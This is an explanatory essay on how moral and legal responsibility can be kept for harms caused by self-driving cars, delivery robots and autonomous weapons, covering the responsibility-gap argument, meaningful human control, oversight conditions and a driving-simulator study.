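# Preserving moral and legal responsibility under human control of autonomous systems

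## What responsibility requires and why autonomous systems strain it

An autonomous system is a machine that acts without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, some weapons, and AI agents that answer mail or make purchases on someone's behalf. When such a system injures somebody, the organisation running it can often point to a person who was "in control", such as a safety driver, a drone operator or a doctor who signed off the diagnosis. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far this settles who is responsible. That person may have had no real chance to intervene, and someone who never operated the system may still owe the victim an explanation or compensation.

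Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which covers several different relations between a person and a harm. The rest comes from an argument, now more than twenty years old, that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap.

### What "responsible" can mean

Most classifications of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and keeps four senses.

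The broadest kind of responsibility is causal. Something is causally responsible for a collision if it is one of the causes. Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary element of a set of conditions that sufficed to bring the event about. Low sun, a badly parked van and software can all meet this definition.

Role-responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as safety engineer or shift supervisor. It can include a duty to prevent harm, and it exists before anything goes wrong. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, quotes the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Organisations can assign such duties badly. Porter and colleagues say people should be practically able to do what their role demands, and give instant human takeover of a self-driving car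 as an example of an unrealistic demand. On their account, an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish blame from a milder relation, answerability. A person is answerable if others can fairly demand reasons from her. She may justify what happened by showing that it wasn't wrong, or excuse it by showing that it was wrong but that blaming her would be unfair. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

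Legal liability is a duty to bear a penalty or to pay. Criminal liability exposes a person to conviction and punishment, and for serious crimes it usually requires a guilty state of mind. Civil liability mostly means compensating the victim. State responsibility belongs to international law, under which a government answers for the unlawful acts of its own organs, the armed forces among them. None of this has to follow blame. An employer who pays for an employee's careless driving may have done nothing wrong, and lawyers call that liability vicarious. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, goes further and allows vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. (Porter and colleagues disagree, at least on the letter: they list causation as a necessary condition of liability.)

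### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens complains that the term has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and people often use "accountable" as a grander word for "responsible".

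Under Bovens's definition, publishing records does not amount to accountability, because no particular body has to examine them. Neither does consulting the public beforehand, because an actor gives account after the fact. Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough, but Bovens also requires that the actor may face consequences, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone.

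Answerability can therefore exist without accountability, and vice versa. A robot's operator may owe an injured passer-by an explanation even if no authority exists that could compel or judge it. A company may have to account to a regulator for an accident even if none of its staff deserves blame.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, which *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) traces to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could influence what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse. Infants, by contrast, are exempt from blame altogether because they lack the capacities that would make them candidates for it. Most writers consider present-day machines exempt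 too.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if she can change the outcome, for instance by hitting a brake. She has guidance control if the outcome comes from her own deliberation and responds to her reasons, even if she could not have changed it. People can exercise both kinds of control through a device, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for anything done with a tool.

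Porter gives a case in which both conditions look doubtful. Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into a street striped with tree shadows. The sensors detect the child late, the car hands control to Jacinta too late for her to respond, and it hits the child. She was formally able to take the wheel, but she had no usable control and had not foreseen the danger.

Ignorance or loss of control excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it, which is why a drunk driver cannot plead slow reactions. Investigators who take the conditions of knowledge and control seriously therefore tend to look back from the moment of harm to earlier choices by people who still had control. Much of the dispute about autonomous systems is over how far back they may look.

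### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual transfers control to the operator by stating how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict its behaviour and act accordingly, but nobody can write such a manual for behaviour that a machine will acquire only in use.

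His best example is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO dog, that adjusts its own gait. The robot learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents could not have expected it, so he asks who is responsible.

Matthias's argument rests on how learning machines are built. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a program she wrote herself, but a neural network contains no readable list of rules, so its makers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method, and if it keeps learning in use, nobody can ever fully check the result. Human supervision does not generally solve the problem, since a person cannot oversee a machine that has better information than she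 has or works too fast for her. Matthias considers a program that detects lung cancer in regions without a pathologist. An expert could be required to verify each diagnosis, but the program is needed only where no such expert is available. He concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

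The argument for a responsibility gap is weak where it moves from "nobody could predict this particular act" to "nobody is responsible for it". Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. He also dismisses statistical forecasts because knowing how most lifts perform does not guarantee against error. Yet drug makers and airlines are held responsible for risks they know only as frequencies, so a defender of the gap has to explain why learning machines differ.

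Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war and added the moral premise that a just war requires someone who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He says that killing people when nobody answers for the decision treats them like vermin. It would also make war crimes impossible to prosecute. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does so for bad reasons of its own, not because of a malfunction or confused orders.

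Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have disclosed the risk to the buyer, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices reflect their work. Blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because armies already blame officers for artillery shells that land off target. That comparison holds as long as autonomy means only unpredictability, but if the weapon really selects its own targets, the officer would be punished for decisions he did not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them but too little to be responsible themselves.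 Deploying the weapon therefore wrongs either its victims, if no one is held responsible, or the officer, if he is punished anyway.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He says that "fire and forget" missiles raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. He grants that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he doubts that this arrangement would last, given faster combat, vulnerable communication links and the advantage to any army that removes the human first. He also points out that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe makes the final decision to fire only in a rather limited sense.

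The two papers share a series of premises, though only Sparrow states the last one as a rule for what people may use. Most later positions reject one particular premise.

1. *Responsibility requires control and knowledge.* Porter denies that a person needs either at the moment of harm. Responsibility, she argues, traces back to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, designers and approvers as well as users. Baum and colleagues drop the requirement for answerability only: a person with a duty to guard against a type of harm had an earlier chance to take precautions, and so owes an answer even if she is blameless. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions. Supporters of strict liability want payment without proof of fault.
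2. *The people around a learning machine sometimes lack control and knowledge.* Advocates of meaningful human control, meaning control of a kind and degree sufficient for people to remain responsible, reply that good design can preserve both. Others look to commanders, or to legal duties on the organisations that set up oversight.
3. *The machine cannot be responsible instead.* Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose legal personhood for some AI agents, on the model of maritime law, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could seize an agent's operating funds in the same way. That would give victims something to claim against, but it leaves Sparrow's point about suffering and blame where it was.
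4. *A harm for which nobody is responsible is unacceptable.* Some philosophers deny this, or deny that there is any gap to worry about.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the gap Matthias and Sparrow described, a gap in culpability, is one of four. The other three can open even when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

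| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain decisions to a forum | An agency allocates welfare with a contractor's software, and the contractor will not explain its errors |
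| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to act on it | A manager sees only a product's technical benefits |

Their "moral accountability" is close to what Baum and colleagues call answerability, and it requires neither a forum nor the threat of a sanction. Public accountability follows Bovens's definition. Active responsibility is forward-looking, like Hart's role-responsibility, and people can fail to meet it long before an accident.

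The scheme corrects Matthias on one point, since learning is not the only source of culpability gaps. Bureaucracies and large companies produced them before neural networks existed, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contribution looks decisive. With an automated car, the contributors include the driver, a manufacturer, software suppliers, a data company, a standards agency and a licensing authority. Porter cites Helen Nissenbaum's warning against confusing obscure responsibility with absent responsibility. Difficulty in finding the person at fault is a problem of evidence, whereas a true culpability gap would remain even if investigators knew everything.

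### The human in, on or out of the loop

Engineers and regulators use three terms to describe the human role. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before the system takes it. A human *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene. A human *out of the loop* neither approves actions nor supervises the system while it runs, though people still designed, configured and switched it on.

The terms describe a person's position but not what the person can achieve from it. They also assume that there are moments when the person can intervene. Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents strain this assumption, because an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour gives its user either too many decisions to review or a summary too coarse to reveal the harm in time. They favour a further role, in which a person sets the rules, limits and triggers for escalation before the agent starts,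 then inspects the results afterwards. Large numbers of physical machines cause a similar problem. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes operators who supervise drone swarms through combined displays and do not steer individual drones.

An invented case shows how the senses of responsibility differ. A company runs six delivery robots on city pavements. Their supervisor, Amira, is on the loop; she watches all six on video and has a stop button for each. One robot has learned to save time by cutting across a car-park entrance. While Amira is freeing another robot from a kerb, it takes this shortcut and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The alarm reaches Amira one second before the impact.

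The robot physically caused the injury, but the provider's route-learning software and the company's decision to send robots down that street are also causes under Porter and colleagues' low threshold for causation.

Amira had a stop button but no time to press it. The operations manager could have assigned her two robots instead of six, and the provider's engineers could have capped the robots' speed near vehicle entrances. They had more control than she did, and they had it earlier. Whether they also meet the knowledge condition depends on what they knew about learned shortcuts and supervisors' reaction times.

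Amira can explain what she saw, but she cannot explain why one person was watching six robots, so the manager must. The pedestrian needs that explanation most. If the city licenses the robots and can suspend the licence, it is a forum in Bovens's sense, and the company has to account to it. Without such a body, the pedestrian may receive only a letter of apology.

If Amira or the manager was careless at work, the company would probably have to pay, through its insurer. The provider may owe compensation if the software was defective. A criminal court would require proof that someone was personally at fault, and on these facts it might find none.

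Suppose instead that the robot had stopped at the entrance and prompted Amira for permission to cross, and that she had pressed "yes" without looking at the video. She would have been in the loop, with time to refuse and a camera showing her the pedestrian. Blaming her would be fair, and the company would most likely still pay.

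## Designing control so that a person remains answerable

Matthias and Sparrow both treat the loss of control as inherent in the machine. Advocates of meaningful human control reply that the loss depends on how people build the machine and organise its use.

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a campaign demand in 2013, when Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36 called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted the effort to centre on a robust definition of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Article 36 explained only briefly what the phrase required. Researchers have since adopted it in medicine, driving and AI generally, although delegates to the United Nations weapons talks now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

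The word "meaningful" in Moyes's phrase "meaningful human control" addressed a real worry, that a person can be in the loop and contribute nothing. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give the example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". For some years, nobody explained in detail what else that person would need for their control to be meaningful.

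### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's term for control that comes from a person's own deliberation. Guidance control has two requirements. First, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act otherwise would lead the person to do so in a good range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may fail this requirement, because he can recognise the reason to help and still be unable to step outside. Second, the process must be the person's own. She must see, on proper evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of them. A victim of brainwashing does not own the results of her decisions, but someone who settles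 an important matter by tossing a coin does, because she knowingly chose a random method.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines. If a drone or a car is part of how people carry out their decisions, both requirements apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

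The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A television viewer sees a champion win match point and switches off, not realising that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. The champion does go on to win. The viewer's belief is true, but he would have held it even if the champion had lost, so Nozick would deny that he knows it. A sensor that reports whether children are near a target has to pass the same kind of test:

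- if children were present, it would report them;
- if no children were present, it would not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system's conduct to follow the relevant people's moral reasons, so that the conduct would change if those reasons did.

Tracking requires more than a good test record. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Accuracy figures from one setting therefore don't establish tracking in another. Probabilistic software can still meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

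The reasons can be those of designers, legislators or anyone else relevant in the chain of control, rather than the operator's. An automated car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten customs of the road, but arguably not one driver's personal interpretation of them. If the car does not let an impatient driver speed, it may still be under good human control, exercised by people other than the driver.

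Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects. The familiar example is the drunk driver, whose responsibility is traced to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this tracing to several people. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and the designers must give him a system that he can check. If he did his part and the system still prevented him from acting as he should, responsibility moves to the people who designed, inspected or maintained it.

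The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, and together they have all the necessary knowledge, but no single person meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a responsibility gap.

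A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on can fail both conditions. Suppose the light means that software has classified a vehicle as hostile. She would press the button even if the vehicle were a misclassified ambulance, so the attack does not vary with her reasons for firing or holding fire. And if nobody has told her what kinds of things the software misclassifies, or she regards herself as merely passing on its output, then its conduct doesn't trace to her. It may still trace to someone else, such as the officer who chose the software's settings and assigned her to the job, if he understood what he was setting up.

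### Which reasons the machine should follow

Engineers who want to build in tracking need to know which human reasons the machine should track. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange the possible reasons by their distance from the action. When a car steers right, for example, the closest reason is that the driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave because she plans to go home, and she plans to go home because she wants an early night. The most distant reason is that she wants to do well at work, which is why she wants the early night.

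In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. He separates motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Similarly, a driver who wants to change lanes and wrongly believes the next lane is empty has a motivating reason to steer into a motorcyclist, but the car should not track that reason. Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory of control borrows from philosophers who excuse manipulated people because they have lost the ability to recognise and act on good reasons, even though they still act on their beliefs and desires. He concludes that control should also depend on good reasons.

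He is surely right about the motorcyclist, but his reading creates a problem in another case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control, since it follows her bad reasons. If only good reasons count, the weapon tracks no relevant reasons and so is not under meaningful human control, even though the commander is plainly culpable. One solution is to treat her as part of the process. She could have recognised the reasons against the attack and called it off, so the arrangement as a whole was responsive to those reasons even though the weapon was not. But an engineer can then no longer test for tracking by examining the machine alone.

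Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking can help identify who is responsible only if at least some reasons belong to particular people, such as a driver's reasons to look after her own passengers. Many consequentialists think instead that everyone has the same reasons, because a bad outcome gives everybody a reason to prevent it. If so, a machine that followed one person's reasons would follow everyone's. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the available reasons do not settle some choices, and that these choices create difficulties for tracing as well as tracking.

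### One car, several designs

Ordinary driving raises fewer of these puzzles, because most people agree about the reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a partly automated car that can normally complete a whole trip unaided, which its manufacturer advertises. The driver must supervise it constantly but need not keep her hands on the wheel. The car does not monitor whether she is alert, and it calls for her intervention with a message and an alarm.

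Suppose this car fails to detect a cyclist at dusk, sounds no alarm and hits him. Tracking has failed, since the car behaved as it would have on an empty road. The driver had good reason to brake, but after forty quiet minutes she had stopped watching. Tracing has probably failed too. She knew that others would hold her responsible, but she believed the advertisements and so misjudged what the car could do. The engineers knew about its weakness at dusk but assumed that drivers would catch the errors. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers like her, who remain in the loop, or legally liable, without being able to steer the system effectively.

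Some changes to the car and its organisation would alter the verdict, and others would not.

| Change | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The terms of use make the driver responsible at all times | No change | Hardly any change: she expects blame but still misjudges the car |
| The automation works only on roads without cyclists | Better: the situation it handles badly no longer arises | No change by itself |
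| A camera follows the driver's gaze, and the car slows when she looks away | Better: she is more likely to see the cyclist and brake | No change by itself |
| Drivers must train on the car's known weaknesses before using it | Somewhat better: she watches harder at dusk | Better: she understands both the car and her role |
| A named safety manager studies the failure rates and approves the conditions of use | Better only if she restricts the car | Better: the car's conduct traces to her |

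Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles, and new training and licensing for users. Their idea of control extends beyond the machine, so a city could improve human control over a car by adding lanes, without changing the car's software. Appointing the safety manager is the easiest change in the table, because the company could do it without altering anything on the road.

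### Finding a person and blaming her fairly

Suppose the manager knew the failure rates, asked for a ban on driving at dusk, lost the argument and signed the approval anyway. She understood both the car and her role, so its conduct traces to her. It is fair to ask her for an explanation, but it's much less clear that she deserves the blame, or most of it, when her superiors had the final word. The tracing condition cannot settle this, because it refers to "legitimate" moral reactions, and she would dispute whether blaming her is legitimate. Tracing supports answerability better than it supports blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do call their conditions necessary, not sufficient, and they say that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as helping to find a culprit afterwards.

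Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come closer to a test of fairness. They translate tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work on.

1. *An explicit moral operating domain.* Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automation can run. Designers should add where it ought to run, and keep it there. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is no part of its proper use.
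2. *Compatible representations.* People and software need matching models of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes the automation is steering while the automation is set to leave the steering to her.
3. *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* Nobody should carry more responsibility than she has authority, or hold more authority than she has the ability to use. In short, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.
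4. *Explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions.* Someone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it. Afterwards, investigators should be able to start from a harm and find the decisions that led to it, which means that organisations must log choices about design, use and policy.

The third property protects the safety manager, whose responsibility exceeded her authority. It also protects a driver warned at the last second, who has authority over the car but cannot use it. Each of the four properties comes in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system which completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, though having all four does not guarantee it.

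Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what an overseer needs in order to do that reliably.

The person overseeing the system needs *causal power*, meaning that she can sufficiently affect the relevant part of the world. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or her colleagues ignore her objections by default. She also needs *epistemic access*, which is sufficient, though not complete, knowledge of her situation, including what the system is doing and what her interventions would achieve. She needs *self-control*, meaning that she can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. An employer can take this away unintentionally by giving her work such as supervising a fleet of automated vehicles, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind would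 wander. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, and they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if a well-meaning overseer was not in a position to be effective, she must have lacked one of the other three conditions and was not morally responsible. An employer who admits that the set-up was hopeless cannot consistently blame her for the result. Amira, the robot supervisor who had a stop button and one second's warning, had no causal power over the collision. The equation needs an exception for people who are at fault for lacking a condition, such as an operator who arrives drunk.

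Designers can supply most of this, but good intentions are harder to ensure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, and suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. The set-up also affects how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

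### Measuring control in a driving simulator

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these properties in partly automated driving. Twenty-four students and researchers from Delft University of Technology, aged 23 to 36, used a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. They drove 1.4 kilometres of two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but not use the pedals.

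Each participant drove once manually and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the automation stopped steering once the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and resumed after she had eased off for more than a second. On every automated trip the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The experimenters had told participants that the automation might fail and that "you need to intervene when it behaves unsafely". After each trip the participants rated statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

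George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four. Under shared control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, took over more often, used less maximum force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured behaviour. They timed reactions from the start of the automation's manoeuvre, but stopped timing at the onset of conflicting forces in one mode and at the shift of authority to the driver in the other. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes.

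The link between behaviour and feelings was much weaker. Of fifteen predicted relations, the data supported only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering forces conflicted with its own. Another result was the opposite of what was predicted, since drivers who reacted later reported more control. George and colleagues suggest that late corrections are larger and may therefore feel more like control. The software followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so feeling understood had little to do with being understood.

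In exploratory comparisons, participants rated shared control higher on perceived control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly. George and colleagues infer that telling people about their responsibility was enough to make them accept it, even when the system's limitations might have stopped them from fulfilling it. This is a problem for the tracing condition, because a company can make drivers feel responsible through brief instructions without engineering the system so that they are able to prevent a crash.

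George and colleagues stress that the study is a first trial of a method. The sample was small and uniform, and simulated danger may not feel real. One question per concept is a weak measure. The ratings covered drivers' awareness of responsibility but not whether anyone could trace a crash back to the decisions behind it. The backward result is also a reason to be wary of certifying a car by asking drivers whether they feel in control.

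### Limits set before launch

Those drivers could still take the wheel. Wood defends human control in a harder case, a weapon that selects and attacks targets after its user can no longer guide or recall it. He argues that she can control it through limits chosen in advance. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. She can also confine it to a particular area and hour, decide which sensors must agree before it fires, and load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike.

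Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The user keeps it away from farmland, or launches it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out on their vehicles. Each limit removes possible outcomes. Wood compares a user whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building to kill the enemies firing from it, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier did not control who was there, but he controlled the grenade and took a known risk, and he can be asked to justify it. Wood calls a machine used in this way *will-extending*.

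Wood contrasts it with *will-offloading* systems, such as software that recommends targets to an officer who has come to trust its judgment more than his own. The officer is in the loop because he approves every strike, but he no longer makes the decisions himself. On Wood's account, an unsupervised weapon can leave its user with more control than a system that requires approval each time.

Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement. A thermostat tracks no moral reasons, yet its owner controls it. If the owner forgets that a visiting colleague falls ill in cold rooms, the owner is at fault, not the thermostat. But the disagreement with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is smaller than Wood suggests, because they apply tracking to people and devices together, and their separate traffic lanes are themselves a limit set before launch.

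But Wood's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He assumes that users act in good faith and know their system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He also excludes machines that keep learning in the field, so his argument doesn't apply to the owners of Matthias's robot pet, which taught itself to gallop. And a user can rule out only what she has thought of, and it is easier to think of what might go wrong with tanks in open country than with a delivery robot on a busy pavement.

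### What could enforce the conditions

A regulator who wants to require meaningful human control first has to decide what it is for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes and argues that different purposes call for different institutions. People hope that human control will bring safety, dignity and responsibility, but these aims can conflict. For example, an emergency brake that overrides the driver may save lives by taking a decision away from her. Robbins, as summarised by Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately. An organisation can put a person at a control panel without making that person's control meaningful.

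The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues illustrate Davidovic's point. Fitting intentions matter for safety, because a malicious overseer will not protect anyone, but they matter much less for responsibility, because that overseer may still be fully to blame. An arrangement with such an overseer could therefore fail an inspection for safety and pass one for responsibility.

Some familiar tools could serve this purpose. Design standards could require a defined operating domain, early warnings and a working override. George and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit the results of control experiments when they seek type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model, and that regulators respond to poor results by asking for redesign or more operator training. Employers could give each overseer a written role, along with the time and authority to fill it. Legislators can make some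 of this compulsory, as the European Union's AI Act does by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Logs could record who approved the roads, the speeds and the staffing. They would also need to record what those people knew at the time, so that others could judge whether the decisions were reasonable.

There is still no agreed way to measure whether a design succeeds. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) finds too little explicit guidance on applying meaningful human control to safety-critical systems, and proposes a general framework. He also describes a model, developed with colleagues, that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that how much control is sufficient remains an open question, to be settled for each context. A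 certifier could therefore use scores to rank two cars by the control they give their drivers, but could not yet say whether either gives enough to make it fair to blame a driver for a crash.

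## Keeping responsibility in the military chain of command

Some armies already use weapons that select their own targets, although there is no agreed measure of human control. Sparrow asks who should bear responsibility for the deaths these weapons cause. Most governments generally place it on the people who decide to field the weapon and those who decide to use it, provided that these people can foresee and limit what it will do.

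Sparrow thought that an officer could not be held responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets in the way she is for a stray artillery shell. Defenders of the chain of command reply that she still decided to release the weapon, and chose where and for how long. The comparison with artillery holds if she can foresee and limit the weapon's effects as well as she can a shell's. If she cannot tell what it will attack, Sparrow is right that she cannot be held responsible in the same way, and we have to look for a responsible person further up the chain, where someone gave her the weapon.

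### What a commander must know before launch

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates to the United Nations weapons talks. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. People should exercise judgement and act in time to affect the outcome, with some potential to intervene, and a working system should hold them to account.

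Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed a shorter list a year earlier in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, based on how soldiers control existing weapons. It has three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that control over its use is effective.

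A missile that nobody can recall after launch could meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard for human control, but it fits less easily with that of Roff and Moyes, who want a potential for timely intervention. Roff and Moyes also want human control over each individual attack, because the duties in the laws of war fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. If one "attack" could last for weeks and extend across a province, a single judgement would have to cover hundreds of strikes.

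Suppose a colonel wants to destroy the truck-mounted rocket launchers that have been shelling a town. She sends up a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until its software recognises a target, and sets it to search ten square kilometres for two hours. The drone classifies a farm lorry stacked with irrigation pipes as a launcher and destroys it, killing the driver and his son.

Suppose a colonel orders an autonomous weapon to attack missile launchers in a given area, and it selects a lorry carrying pipes. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the capacity to select a target as the defining feature of an autonomous weapon. This capacity distinguishes such weapons from software that advises a human on targets, and from missiles that fly to a target a human has already chosen. It also creates a legal difficulty, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify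 that a target is military, and the colonel never saw the lorry. She could reply that she verified in advance, by choosing an area and an hour in which anything shaped like a launcher would be one. That might be a good reply in open desert, but in an irrigated valley, where pipes are common, it depends on whether she knew, or should have asked, how the software tells pipes from launchers.

### Three roles and a ladder of control

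In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue against a single standard of human control for all weapons. They start from what the human is there to do and identify three roles.

- The *fail-safe actor* keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive civilian harm.
- The *accountability attractor* is in a position that meets the legal conditions for responsibility, so that a court can properly hold her to account if the weapon breaks the law.
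- The *moral agency enactor* makes sure that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

One person can fill some of these roles and not others. If the colonel's radio link to the drone failed after launch, she could not act as a fail-safe. She might still be accountable for the launch. But she never made a decision about the driver or his son, and careful testing of the drone would not have changed that.

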